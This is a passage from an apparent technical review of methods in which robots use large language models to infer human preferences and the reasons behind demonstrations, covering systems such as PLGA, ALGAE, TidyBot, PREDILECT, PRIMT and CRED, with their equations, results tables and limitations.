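GPT-4 receives only the fact that the path changed, not the trajectories themselves, so a person who steered around the drill and a person who went over to pick it up would produce the same prompt. GPT-4 can use only common sense about drills to choose between the two explanations. Peng and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest using details of the movement, such as how much distance the person kept from an obstacle.

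PLGA also treats its choice as certain. A full calculation would average over all the preferences $\theta$ that might be behind the behaviour:

$$P(\hat s \mid s,\ell) = \sum_{\theta} P(\hat s \mid s,\ell,\theta)\,P(\theta \mid s,\ell)$$

where $s$ is the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $\hat s$ the reduced picture. PLGA replaces the sum with the single likeliest $\theta$. If GPT-4 gives one preference 55% and another 45%, the second has no influence on what the robot learns, and since the method runs only once, later demonstrations can't revive it.

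### How often the guessed preference helped

Peng and colleagues tested nine preferences on a simulated tabletop, three for each of three tasks. When the robot picked things up, the hidden preference was for a ripe tomato, a container that can hold food, or a bowl for dry cereal. When it put things down, the hidden preference was for a non-electronic surface, a stable surface, or the right kind of bin. When it swept food into a sink, it had to infer whether to avoid hot objects, objects unsuitable for sweeping across, or sharp objects. A program gave 20 demonstrations of each preference, ten with the relevant feature in the scene and ten without. The test scenes included objects that fitted the preference but had not appeared in training.

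PLGA tended to succeed more often than both LGA and ordinary imitation, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences, even with one-sided tests. Results for the others varied considerably, and the researchers say more trials may be needed. The conditions also favoured an LLM, because the researchers chose preferences that people generally share, such as not wanting a robot to sweep food across a hot stove.

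For personal preferences, they needed the version that asks the person. They first confirmed that GPT-4's scores had higher entropy for tasks such as finding someone's favourite food than for the nine generic preferences (p = 0.005). They chose the threshold of 1.0 based on this comparison, so we don't yet know whether it works for other tasks.

Twelve people then took part in a study at a computer. Each read six short scenarios, such as having guests over for dinner. In one condition they described a preference in a sentence, and in the other they corrected GPT-4's list of relevant objects, as in LGA. Participants found writing the sentence less demanding, with the largest differences in effort and frustration, but rated their own performance about the same in both conditions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the lower demand is unsurprising, since writing a sentence is easier than checking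 a list.

The policies trained on those sentences also did significantly better than LGA's. The researchers call LGA the strongest competitor, ahead of a version of PLGA that acted on GPT-4's best guess without asking. So for personal preferences, guessing the reason worked no better than having no reason, and the improvement came from asking. The study doesn't show whether the robot would ask at the right times, because every participant had to state a preference.

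A person used a real Spot robot to demonstrate walking straight over a shirt on the floor but going around a drill. In new scenes, the robot walked across a pair of trousers and went around a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration. In a second task, it learned to use the recycling bin when there was one. Peng and colleagues report consistent success but give no rates.

The generalisation to the laptop is impressive, but this one test reveals little about the reason for the detour around the drill. The reason could be "avoid electronics", but it could also be "avoid hard objects", "avoid expensive objects" or "avoid anything I could trip over". Any of these would also lead the robot around a laptop. A test with a hammer on the floor would have separated the first reason from the second, because a hammer is hard but not electronic.

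### Comparing the demonstration with the robot's own attempt

Later in 2024, several of the same researchers published ALGAE, which gives the LLM the movement as well as the scene. This is the method from the coffee task, in which GPT-4o names the feature that distinguishes the person's path from the one the robot would currently choose. Such a contrastive explanation addresses why the person took this path rather than the robot's, which is a much narrower question than why the person moved as they did.

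The robot's own path also tells GPT-4o what the robot has already learned. Peng and colleagues chose a path for this purpose because an LLM can interpret it more easily than a list of weights. In each round, ALGAE improves the set of features $\phi$ and the weights $\theta$ in turn:

$$\phi^{k+1} = \arg\max_{\phi}\; p(\phi \mid \theta^k,\tau), \qquad \theta^{k+1} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; p(\tau \mid \phi^{k+1},\theta)$$

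where $\tau$ is the demonstration and $k$ counts the rounds. The LLM approximates the first step by proposing one new feature and writing code to compute it. The second step is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then plans a new path and compares it with the demonstration. If they still differ too much, another round begins, and the prompt lists the known features so that GPT-4o has to name a different one.

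Suppose the robot knows only that it should reach the goal, and the person carries an upright cup around the laptop. The robot's first path goes straight over the laptop, so GPT-4o proposes distance to the laptop as a feature. Once IRL has learned a weight for it, the robot also goes around the laptop but still tilts the cup, so GPT-4o then proposes the cup's orientation.

Refitting the weights provides a check that PLGA lacks. If GPT-4o proposes distance to an apple as a feature and the demonstrations show no preference about apples, IRL is unlikely to give that feature a large weight. But this check only catches reasons that fail to explain the demonstration. In the two-route example, the detour around the laptop also brought the cup closer to the person. If GPT-4o proposed closeness to the person, IRL would give it a weight, the robot would take the detour, and the loop would stop even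 though the robot had learned the wrong reason.

The test that ends the loop raises another problem. Peng and colleagues compared the two paths using the true features of the simulated person's reward, which a real robot doesn't have. The algorithm uses those features to determine which differences matter. A robot that compared raw joint positions would try to explain every stray elbow movement and would keep adding features. The researchers consider human judgement the ideal test, but every round would then require some of the person's attention, which their experiments don't account for.

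### ALGAE's scores, and the feature it did not help with

The simulated tests used three small grid worlds and a robot arm carrying coffee. In the grid worlds, the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or go to water. For the arm, the true preference concerned the laptop, the human, the height above the table or the orientation of the cup. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best, and the test scenes differed from those in the demonstrations.

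Peng and colleagues compared ALGAE with two prompting baselines. In one, GPT-4o proposed all the features at once from the task description, without a pair of trajectories to compare. In the other, GPT-4o also set the weights. In the grid worlds, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00, while the baselines scored between 0.72 and 0.90. The table shows the results for the arm when the goal had moved.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | LLM proposes features | LLM proposes features and weights | Random path |
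|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Human | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The researchers write that ALGAE did better on all features, but on the human feature it scored 0.66 when the goal had moved, against 0.67 for the baseline in which GPT-4o wrote the whole reward. When the objects had moved, both scored 0.53. Keeping hot coffee away from people may be so obvious that GPT-4o didn't need a demonstration to think of it. Each score averages just three random seeds, and the laptop is the only one of the four features for which ALGAE's lead is much larger than the margin of error.

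The prompt also helped GPT-4o by describing the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, pointing out which numbers gave the positions of the human and the laptop, and suggesting that it think about the robot's orientation. These hints left few candidate explanations. In a real kitchen, the prompt would have to cover many more objects, and nobody would know which to point out.

Clutter hurt the prompting baseline more than it hurt ALGAE, though. On a Spot robot, a person gave three demonstrations of each of three tasks: approaching a watering can, raising the hand to the right height above a plant pot, and carrying a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE's lead over the stronger baseline was larger on the robot than in simulation. Without two paths to compare, GPT-4o had added the robot's position relative to every object in the room to its list of features. Showing it two paths keeps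 the list short, which helps even when the list is imperfect.

ALGAE's main limitation, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge, is that it works only where the LLM's prior agrees with the behaviour the person wants. If someone carries a cup in a wide arc because of a sore shoulder, GPT-4o will probably attribute the arc to the laptop.

### How general the reason should be

A reason can fit the demonstration and still be too narrow or too broad. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who puts a paintbrush into a bag for an art class. Modelling clay belongs in the bag too if the person intends to pack art supplies, but not if they intend to set aside painting supplies.

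Like ALGAE, GIFT shows GPT-4o the person's demonstrations beside reference paths, such as those from a shortest-path planner. But it prompts GPT-4o for a general intent, such as keeping liquids away from electronics that water could damage, rather than a feature such as the height of coffee above a laptop. When the robot later encounters an unfamiliar object, GPT-4o uses the intent to match it to an object from training or mark it as irrelevant. If it matches clay to the paintbrush from training, for example, the robot treats the clay as the paintbrush and applies the reward it has already learned, with no new human input.

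On four tabletop tasks with over 50 new objects, GIFT picked the better of two trajectories more often than methods that matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their names, or with GPT-4o but without an intent. It beat the next best method by 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% for placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching by appearance wrongly paired a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by name wrongly paired it with a toothbrush.

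Amin and colleagues measured how similar the inferred intents were to the true ones and found them closer than a generic sentence was, such as that the human prefers to move objects. This is a low bar, which shows that GPT-4o identified the right subject. But "art supplies" and "painting supplies" are also close in meaning, and the difference between them determines what happens to the clay. The researchers note that the model varies unpredictably in how general an intent it infers.

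GIFT does not later test the intent against the person's behaviour. It learns the reward separately and uses the intent only to match objects, whereas ALGAE at least refits its reward with each proposed feature. GIFT also has no measure of confidence and always produces a guess. Amin and colleagues propose adding a confidence measure so that the robot could ask the person more questions, much as PLGA does when entropy is high.

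### Rules from a handful of choices

Tidying a room raises the same problem in a simpler form, because the human input is a few decisions about where things go. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova et al., 2023) uses an LLM to turn these decisions into a rule. If a person puts yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet, the LLM summarises this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The robot can then put away navy socks and a beige shirt without asking.

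Wu and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They wrote the person's choices as lines of Python code, each assigning an object to a place, and had the model complete a comment summarising them. A second prompt contained only this summary and the new objects, so any detail the summary left out was lost.

The test used 96 scenarios written as text, each with two to five places to put things and two example objects for each place. The table gives the share of new objects that ended up in the right place.

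| Information the method used | Accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|
| LLM's common sense, no examples | 45.6% |
| Nearest example in a hand-built word taxonomy | 67.5% |
| Examples given to the LLM, no summary | 78.5% |
| Nearest example by CLIP, a model of images and text | 83.7% |
| Examples summarised by the LLM | 91.2% |
| Examples summarised by a person | 97.5% |

With an average of 3.5 places per scenario, random placement would be right roughly 30% of the time. The LLM's common sense improved on that only a little, because its choices were sensible but often differed from the person's. A few examples from the person doubled the accuracy. Most of the information the robot needed therefore came from the person, and the LLM inferred what the examples had in common. Rules based on an attribute, such as plastic in one place and metal in another, were the hardest to infer, at 85.6% accuracy.

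The rule can also be too narrow. Two older versions of GPT-3 often summarized the examples by just listing the objects, which is accurate but doesn't help place new ones. One of them, text-davinci-002, placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones.

TidyBot's rules, which text-davinci-003 summarized from a person's examples, put 91.8% of the example objects where the person had put them and misplaced the rest. A robot could catch these mistakes without more human input by applying the rule to the examples and asking the language model for a new summary if they disagree. Wu and colleagues measured this accuracy but didn't build the check into the method. Because the rule is a short sentence, the person could also read and correct it, which is much harder with a neural network.

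Even if a rule fits all the examples, the person may be following a different one. Someone may keep white socks and yellow shirts in the drawer because they wear them at home, not because of their color. In a study with 40 people from the researchers' institutions, participants preferred the placements from summaries in 46.9% of cases and those from CLIP in 19.1%, and had no preference in the rest. But they were judging which placement fitted the examples they had been given, not where a robot should put their own belongings.

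On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. All the errors came from finding, recognising or handling the objects. The LLM chose the right place for every object the camera found, given the category the image model assigned, so these eight scenarios were evidently easier for it than the 96 text-only ones.

### Reading the reasons that people write

A robot can ask for the reason instead of guessing it. A choice between two videos gives at most one bit of information, but the person who made it can often explain why. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) collected such explanations about a robot moving through a corridor with three people in it.

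GPT-4 receives the remark and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. For each feature the remark mentions, GPT-4 returns whether the value was high or low and whether the person liked it. If someone writes that the robot kept away from people and moved slowly, GPT-4 returns a high distance to humans and a low speed, both positive.

A search program then finds the stretch of the chosen video where each feature was highest or lowest. Holk and colleagues call these stretches highlights, and use them to tell the reward model which part of a video earned the person's approval. Training aims to minimise

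$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \;-\; \alpha_+\,\mathbb{E}_{h^+}\!\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lambda^l\,\hat r_{j-l}\Big] \;+\; \alpha_-\,\mathbb{E}_{h^-}\!\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lambda^l\,\hat r_{j-l}\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The second term raises the predicted reward $\hat r$ in positive highlights $h^+$, and the third lowers it in negative highlights $h^-$. $L$ is the length of a highlight, $j$ is its last moment, $\lambda$ gives earlier moments less weight, and $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ set how much the remarks count. Because the loss also includes the comparison, a misread remark does not erase the person's choice.

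How often did GPT-4 misread the remarks? Holk and colleagues compared its output with that of a human labeller:

| | Feature | Liked or disliked | High or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.71% | 77.14% | 80% |
| False positives | 11.54% | 13.04% | 8% |

The accuracies exactly match 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, which suggests a small sample. If GPT-4 overlooks a feature, this does little harm, because the robot still learns from the comparison. Adding a feature that the person never mentioned is worse, because the robot then learns from a reason the person didn't give.

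Most of the errors agreed with the description of the robot's general goal, which was also in the prompt. Holk and colleagues find this reassuring, and the error rate falls to a few per cent if such readings count as correct. But it is a concern when the aim is to learn what an individual wants, because GPT-4 filled gaps in the remarks with what a person in that situation would plausibly say. The feature it misread most was speed, where reaching the goal quickly conflicts with making people feel safe. The researchers recognise the risk and suggest telling the model not to draw such inferences when it is used for personalisation.

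Forty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of videos, and half of the people had a text box for giving reasons. When people in that group had a preference, they gave a reason 61.44% of the time. The instructions told them to leave the box empty if they were unsure why they preferred a video, which probably kept out some invented reasons. From 400 comparisons per group, the robot reached a reward of just over 0.8 with the reasons and about 0.6 without them.

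PREDILECT's best-known result is that it needed 200 queries instead of 400 in two standard simulated control tasks. In these tasks, a program made the comparisons and also supplied the reasons in the form that GPT-4 would normally produce. The result shows how much accurate reasons help, but it doesn't test the method on real people's remarks or account for GPT-4's errors in reading them. A comparison with a written reason also takes longer than one without, so halving the number of queries saves less than half the time.

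The three features limit what the method can learn. If someone says they dislike a video because the robot hesitated in a doorway, no feature matches that reason, so the robot learns only which video the person chose.

### Reasons as directions in the reward model

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, removed the need for a list of features. This is a different team from the one behind Masked IRL, and its method is called ReCouPLe. It does not ask an LLM to interpret the reason. A pretrained text encoder, T5, turns it into a vector $\psi$, while a trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The method then splits the trajectory's vector in two:

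$$\phi_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_\parallel(\tau)$$

$\phi_\parallel$ points along the stated reason, and $\phi_\perp$ contains everything else. Multiplying each part by the task description's vector $\theta$ gives two rewards that add up to the total. Training requires the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two variants also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the reward from $\phi_\perp$.

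For example, suppose that two numbers describe each object, the first for size and the second for colour, that $\theta = (1,1)$, and that the person always chooses a large red cube over a small blue one. A network that has learned both patterns might assign $(2,2)$ to the large red cube and $(0,0)$ to the small blue one. Their rewards are then 4 and 0, which fits the choices perfectly. But if the colours are swapped, the large blue cube gets $(2,0)$ and the small red one $(0,2)$, so both rewards are 2.

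If the person adds "because the cube is larger", $\psi$ is $(1,0)$. Only the first number may explain the choice, so the difference in the second adds a penalty of $(2-0)^2 = 4$. Training reduces that difference to zero, and the robot then prefers the large cube in any colour. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which don't each correspond to a feature like size or colour, so the network has to learn to align trajectories with the reasons.

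Hwang and colleagues ran almost exactly this test with a simulated arm. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, and at test time the colours were swapped. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, a reward learned from comparisons alone was right for 54.0% of pairs. Training on two tasks together raised this to 60.0%, and adding reasons with the stricter variant raised it to 82.0%. When the robot worked from camera images, the reward learned from comparisons alone was right only 16.7% of the time, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to choose by colour. With reasons and four tasks, the figure was 96.0%.

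In one of the four tasks without images, pulling the larger cube, the stricter variant did worse than ordinary training on all four tasks (86.0% versus 90.7%). A looser variant, which requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than everything else, often did better in tests where the reasons varied from one comparison to the next.

People may not have to give a reason every time. Accuracy on the picking task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, and participants in PREDILECT gave reasons more than twice as often. Varying the wording didn't lower accuracy, which rose to 86.7% with sixteen different phrasings of the same reason.

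However, a program generated all these reasons. In the cube tasks, it chose by size and always gave size as the reason, so its reasons were never wrong. In other tasks, it picked one of several reasons, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its contribution to the preferred trajectory's advantage. It therefore sometimes gave a minor reason, and could even cite a feature on which the preferred trajectory was no better than the other, or worse. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons and that real ones may be noisy or costly to collect.

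If a person chooses a movement because it is smoother but writes that it was faster, training would steer the reward towards speed, because the objective treats the stated reason as the real one. Other comparisons could reveal the mistake if the person also preferred slow, smooth movements to fast, jerky ones, but ReCouPLe doesn't check for such contradictions. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly trains a robot's reward model to reproduce both the choice and a label for its reason, and combines the result with a separate reward for completing the task.

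## Generating analogous situations from a few human examples

We can use a person's reason for a detour to predict what they would do in situations they never demonstrated. Someone who steers coffee around a laptop because a spill would ruin it would presumably steer around a tablet too. An LLM can generate hundreds of such situations without taking any of the person's time. But the robot can learn from a generated situation only if it is labelled with the right behaviour or the better of two behaviours.

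The source of each label depends on what the LLM generates. If it generates the same task in a new scene, with the laptop and the cup's destination moved, the robot can reuse the label from the original example by assuming that the person would take a similar route. If it changes one factor to test a suspected reason for the person's choice, such as by putting a lid on the cup, the robot should ask the person for the label because nobody knows the right answer in advance. If it keeps the scene and generates a better or worse movement through it, the LLM usually supplies the label itself in current methods.

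### One demonstration replayed in new scenes

*LLM Trainer* (George and Barati Farimani, 2025) uses an LLM to turn even a single demonstration into hundreds. A demonstration has hundreds of timesteps, too many to show the LLM as images, so the LLM starts with a short description of the task, images of the first and last timesteps, and the positions of the robot and the objects at about every fifth timestep. It then selects the timesteps that seem important. In a second call, the LLM also sees the images from those timesteps and writes an annotation that lists the key poses of the gripper, the objects that matter at each pose, and how to adjust the pose if those objects move.

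For each new scene, the LLM receives the annotation and one observation of the new layout, and returns adjusted key poses. Software then shifts and rotates each stretch of the recorded path so that its ends meet the new poses. The robot follows the new path, and the software saves the movement as a new demonstration if the task succeeds.

The same annotation can serve for every new scene, so it pays to find a good one. George and Barati Farimani do this with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options whose success rates are unknown. Before each attempt, the software draws a random success rate for every annotation $i$:

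$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(n_{\text{suc},i}+1,\; n_{\text{fail},i}+1)$$

Here $n_{\text{suc},i}$ and $n_{\text{fail},i}$ count the annotation's successes and failures so far. The annotation with the highest draw produces the next movement. Suppose one annotation has eight successes and two failures, and another has a single success. Their distributions average 0.75 and 0.67, but the second is wide enough that its draw is the higher one 42% of the time. An annotation with one success and nine failures would almost never have the highest draw. The software can also request a new annotation when its simulations suggest that this would be worthwhile over the remaining attempts, and it keeps the new one only if its first attempt succeeds.

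The table shows how often the generated movements succeeded in simulation. The first three tasks started from ten human demonstrations, and the block tasks from one. In the earlier methods, MimicGen and OneACTPlay, an expert marks up the demonstrations by hand.

| Task | New annotation every time | Best annotation | Whole process, including the search | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mug in a drawer | 12% | 44% | 36.1% | 29.5% |
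| Cook and serve in a kitchen | 20% | 60% | 50.5% | 42.7% |
| Load a coffee machine | 39% | 89% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| Pick up and place a block | 65% | 92% | 84.5% | 81.7% |
| Stack two blocks | 34% | 89% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Stack them in either order | 14% | 58% | 40.9% | – |

George and Barati Farimani describe the gain from the best annotation as two- to threefold, though in their table it ranges from 1.4 to 4.1 times. The LLM's contribution is clearest in the last task, where the marked goal positions swapped colours in half the runs, so the blocks had to go in the opposite order. The LLM could infer this from the image, whereas the earlier methods apply fixed rules to object positions.

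The earlier methods started from the same human demonstrations, so the LLM removed only the need for an expert to mark them up. The data generated with the LLM was at least as useful as the earlier methods' data in most tasks. After training on 400 generated examples of block stacking, all derived from one human demonstration, a policy succeeded 87.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for one trained on OneACTPlay's data. With ten human demonstrations, the two kinds of data were about equally useful, and in the kitchen task MimicGen's data was better (100% against 92.4%).

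On a real Franka arm, the system needed 132 attempts to collect 100 successful examples of putting a mug in a drawer. A policy trained on these examples succeeded in 60% of 20 trials, while directly executing the movements planned with the best annotation succeeded in 80%. George and Barati Farimani note that the attempts take time and may require someone to supervise the robot, which would offset some of the human time the method saves.

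The success check covers only the task, so an inherited label is not reliable evidence that a run respects the person's preferences. Suppose the demonstration is the coffee detour, and the annotation lists the cup and its destination but leaves out the laptop. The adapted path keeps the shape of the detour, so the arm curves around the laptop's old position and may pass right over its new one. The cup still arrives, so the software saves the run as a good demonstration even if the arm passed over the laptop.

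A model can also add new instructions to existing robot recordings. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to generate alternative instructions and matching actions. This doubled the success rate in navigation experiments in three indoor and outdoor environments, compared with training on the original data alone. The model supplied both the new instructions and the actions that count as following them, so only the scenes came from the recordings.

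### Changing one thing and asking about it

An earlier method without an LLM asked the person before letting a label carry over. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when it has to fetch a glass one. The owner demonstrates the right movement once. Software then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot behave correctly:

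$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\; \lvert\Delta\phi\rvert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}\rvert < \epsilon \;\text{ for every } t$$

$\lvert\Delta\phi\rvert$ is the number of changed properties, such as the mug's colour or material. $a_t^{\text{cf}}$ is the robot's action in the changed scene at time $t$, $a_t^h$ is the owner's action, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed between them. If turning the glass mug into a ceramic one is enough to bring the robot's actions within $\epsilon$ of the owner's, the owner watches both runs and says whether the material should matter. If it should not, the software copies the demonstration into scenes with every other material, and each copy keeps the owner's actions.

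One answer can therefore produce many demonstrations. On VIMA, the simulated tabletop later used to test LGA, the answer "colour doesn't matter" can turn one demonstration into 81. If the answer is wrong, the error can affect just as many demonstrations.

Peng and colleagues tested the questions on 20 people, who gave 240 responses. Participants identified the cause of a failure significantly more often after seeing the changed scene than after seeing only the failure (p < .001). When the changed property mattered for the goal, participants said so 79% of the time. In the other 21%, they would have accepted wrong labels, even though the researchers had told them the goal.

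The software searched through every property on a known list, which would be impractical in a cluttered home. Peng and colleagues suggest learning a prior over which changes to try, and an LLM could supply one. *Variation theory*, from education research, holds that people learn a concept by seeing some aspects vary while others stay constant, which gives some guidance on what to generate. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024) applied this theory to examples written by LLMs. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) used it in Mocha, a tool for teaching a program to sort text into categories.

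In Mocha, an LLM writes examples that fit the program's current rule but that it would categorize differently. Gebreegziabher and colleagues give the example of a person who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. Grilled cheese is a useful test because the definition excludes it but an LLM would call it a sandwich. The LLM proposes a label for each new example, and the person accepts or rejects it. In a study with 18 participants, Mocha made labelling significantly more efficient.

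This arrangement would suit robots well, since the LLM generates the examples and the person makes the final decision. But it is harder to set up for robots, because each new example must be a scene in which the robot can plan a movement, whereas a new example for Mocha is just a sentence.

### Imagined movements that the model labels itself

When a robot learns by trial and error, its first attempts are all bad. If one attempt to press a button drifts upwards and another drifts to the left, it is hard to say which is better. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the benchmark's reward on only 58.2% of such pairs.

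RL-SaLLM-F has GPT-4o-mini write a movement that does the task better than a real attempt, as a list of positions starting from the same state. The software stores this list as the better of the two without checking. The arm never carries out the generated movement, which may be physically impossible. An impossible movement is acceptable here because the reward model scores one state at a time, so it needs only examples of good states.

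On the button task, having GPT-4o-mini judge each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent judgements raised its accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8%. Adding imagined movements raised it further, to 72.3%. The imagined movements helped the robot improve rather than making GPT-4o-mini a better judge, and Tu and colleagues think the robot's more varied attempts were then easier to tell apart.

On eight simulated tasks, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE, a standard method that received labels computed from the true reward, though it learned more slowly on some tasks. Its success rate was much lower without the imagined movements. When it used only the imagined movements and no judgements of real attempts, it improved quickly at first but often became unstable.

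Tu and colleagues checked the assumed labels by scoring the imagined movements with the true reward. The imagined movements scored higher on average than the real attempts that GPT-4o-mini had preferred, but an average doesn't show how many individual labels were wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *PRIMT* that RL-SaLLM-F performed poorly early in training on harder tasks, and attributed this to the assumption that the imagined movement is always better.

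The assumption is even riskier for personal preferences. An LLM given only the goal of moving the cup to the other side of the table might generate a straight path over the laptop. If the robot used this method on a person's demonstration of a detour around the laptop, it would record the straight path as better and learn the opposite of what the person showed it.

PRIMT treats its generated movements more cautiously. Before training starts, GPT-4o plans the task in steps and writes code to carry out the plan. Running this code from different starting positions and with different settings, such as approach height, produces 200 movements. Some fail, but comparing a failed attempt to press a button with random flailing still gives a clearer result than comparing two random movements. Models then judge every pair from text and images, so a movement doesn't count as better just because an LLM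 generated it.

During training, GPT-4o also edits good movements to make them slightly worse. For example, it adds a hesitation before the gripper grasps a cube, or makes the gripper hold the cube too long before releasing it. The software discards large edits, and GPT-4o has to confirm that the edited version is worse. Each edit gives the reward model information that an ordinary comparison lacks, because it shows where in the movement the difference lies. An extra loss makes use of this:

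$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \sum_t H_t \log\!\bigl(1+e^{\,r(s_t^{\text{cf}})-r(s_t^{*})}\bigr) + \sum_t (1-H_t)\,\bigl(r(s_t^{*})-r(s_t^{\text{cf}})\bigr)^2$$

$s_t^*$ is the state at time $t$ in the original movement, $s_t^{\text{cf}}$ is the state in the edited one, and $r$ is the learned reward. $H_t$ is 1 at the edited moments and 0 elsewhere. The first sum pushes the edited movement's reward below the original's at the edited moments, and the second keeps the two rewards equal everywhere else.

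Wang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well the learned reward matched the true one. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect match and negative for anything worse than a constant guess. For picking up an object, it was 0.84 with the edited movements and 0.34 without them. For stacking cubes, it was 0.78 with them and −2.28 without. Leaving out the 200 initial movements mainly slowed early learning, while leaving out the edited ones lowered the final success rate.

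On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT outperformed the other methods that use model-generated labels and did nearly as well as a version that used labels from the true reward. Wang and colleagues then transferred the learned policies to a real Kinova arm, which lifted a block in seven of ten trials and stacked two blocks in six of ten. With policies from PrefCLM, which also uses LLM feedback, the arm succeeded in four lifting trials and two stacking trials.

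All these labels follow the benchmark's definition of good behaviour. A hesitation before grasping wastes time in a simulator, but someone working next to the arm might prefer it because it gives them a moment to move their hand. PRIMT has no step in which that person could object. The experiments with LLM Trainer, RL-SaLLM-F and PRIMT show that robots can learn tasks from generated examples, but they did not measure whether people agreed with the labels of those examples.

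### Generated scenes without a language model

CRED makes a useful comparison because it invents new scenes without an LLM and leaves every label to the person. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, present its current form, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) had already proposed asking people about "imagined" scenarios. The method keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights $w$, samples some very different sets of weights from it, and plans the best path for each. It then searches for the scene $\theta$ and the pair of paths $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ whose comparison would reveal most about the weights:

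$$\max_{\theta}\;\max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B}\; H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\bigl[H(w \mid I)\bigr]$$

$H(w)$ is the entropy of the distribution before the person answers, and $\mathbb{E}_I[H(w\mid I)]$ is the average entropy after the answer $I$. Bayesian optimisation searches over scenes, using those tried so far to predict which others are worth trying.

The two-route example shows why the scene matters. Comparing the straight route with the detour could not distinguish someone who wants to protect the laptop from someone who wants the coffee close by. Suppose the laptop is instead next to the person, and the choice is between a path that passes near both and one that stays a unit further from both. With the same weights as before, someone who wants to protect the laptop chooses the distant path 88% of the time, and someone who wants the coffee close by chooses it 12% of the time. If the two preferences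 were equally likely beforehand, the answer now gives 0.47 bits of information about which one the person has.

One of CRED's simulated tasks was carrying coffee across a table with a laptop, a phone, fruit and other objects on it. With ten simulated people, the correlation between the learned and true rewards passed 0.95 within ten comparisons and ended at 0.979. A baseline that stayed in one scene levelled off at a correlation of around 0.60 across the three simulated tasks.

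Tung and colleagues also had 25 people answer six comparisons per task with each of three methods. The table gives the median rating for how easy the comparisons were and the median correlation with the reward the researchers asked participants to teach.

| Method | Coffee on a table | Delivery route | Ease of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random paths in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
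| Best-guess policy in a fixed scene | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant except against random paths in the coffee task. Participants also reported a lower workload with CRED. These results are good evidence that people can judge invented scenes, and that carefully chosen scenes are easier to judge than random ones.

CRED still relies on common sense that the researchers supplied by hand. In the study with participants, its features grouped the objects into fruit, accessories and electronics, so the robot did not have to learn that a phone and a laptop belong together. An LLM could provide such groups for unfamiliar objects. It could also supply a prior over the weights to replace CRED's uniform one, which Tung and colleagues say domain knowledge could improve. They did not test either use of an LLM.

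People can also rate the generated behaviour directly. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes an online study in which participants judged whether generated robot navigation looked more competent than the original. The scenarios included ten where a model had correctly predicted that people would find the original incompetent, and ten where it was wrong about this. Studies of LLM-generated situations could use the same split to show how people react when the model has misjudged them.

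### A tablet, a candle and an empty box

Suppose that a person has demonstrated one detour around a laptop with a cup of coffee, and that an LLM proposes three new scenes. In place of the laptop there is a tablet, a lit candle or an empty laptop box. The LLM also gives four possible reasons for the detour, with probabilities. In this invented case, the reasons lead to the following paths:

| Reason for the detour | Probability | Tablet | Candle | Empty box |
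|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee ruins electronics | 60% | around | straight | straight |
| The arm should avoid anything delicate or dangerous | 20% | around | around | straight |
| The arm should avoid large, flat objects | 5% | around | straight | around |
| The arm should never pass over any object | 15% | around | around | around |

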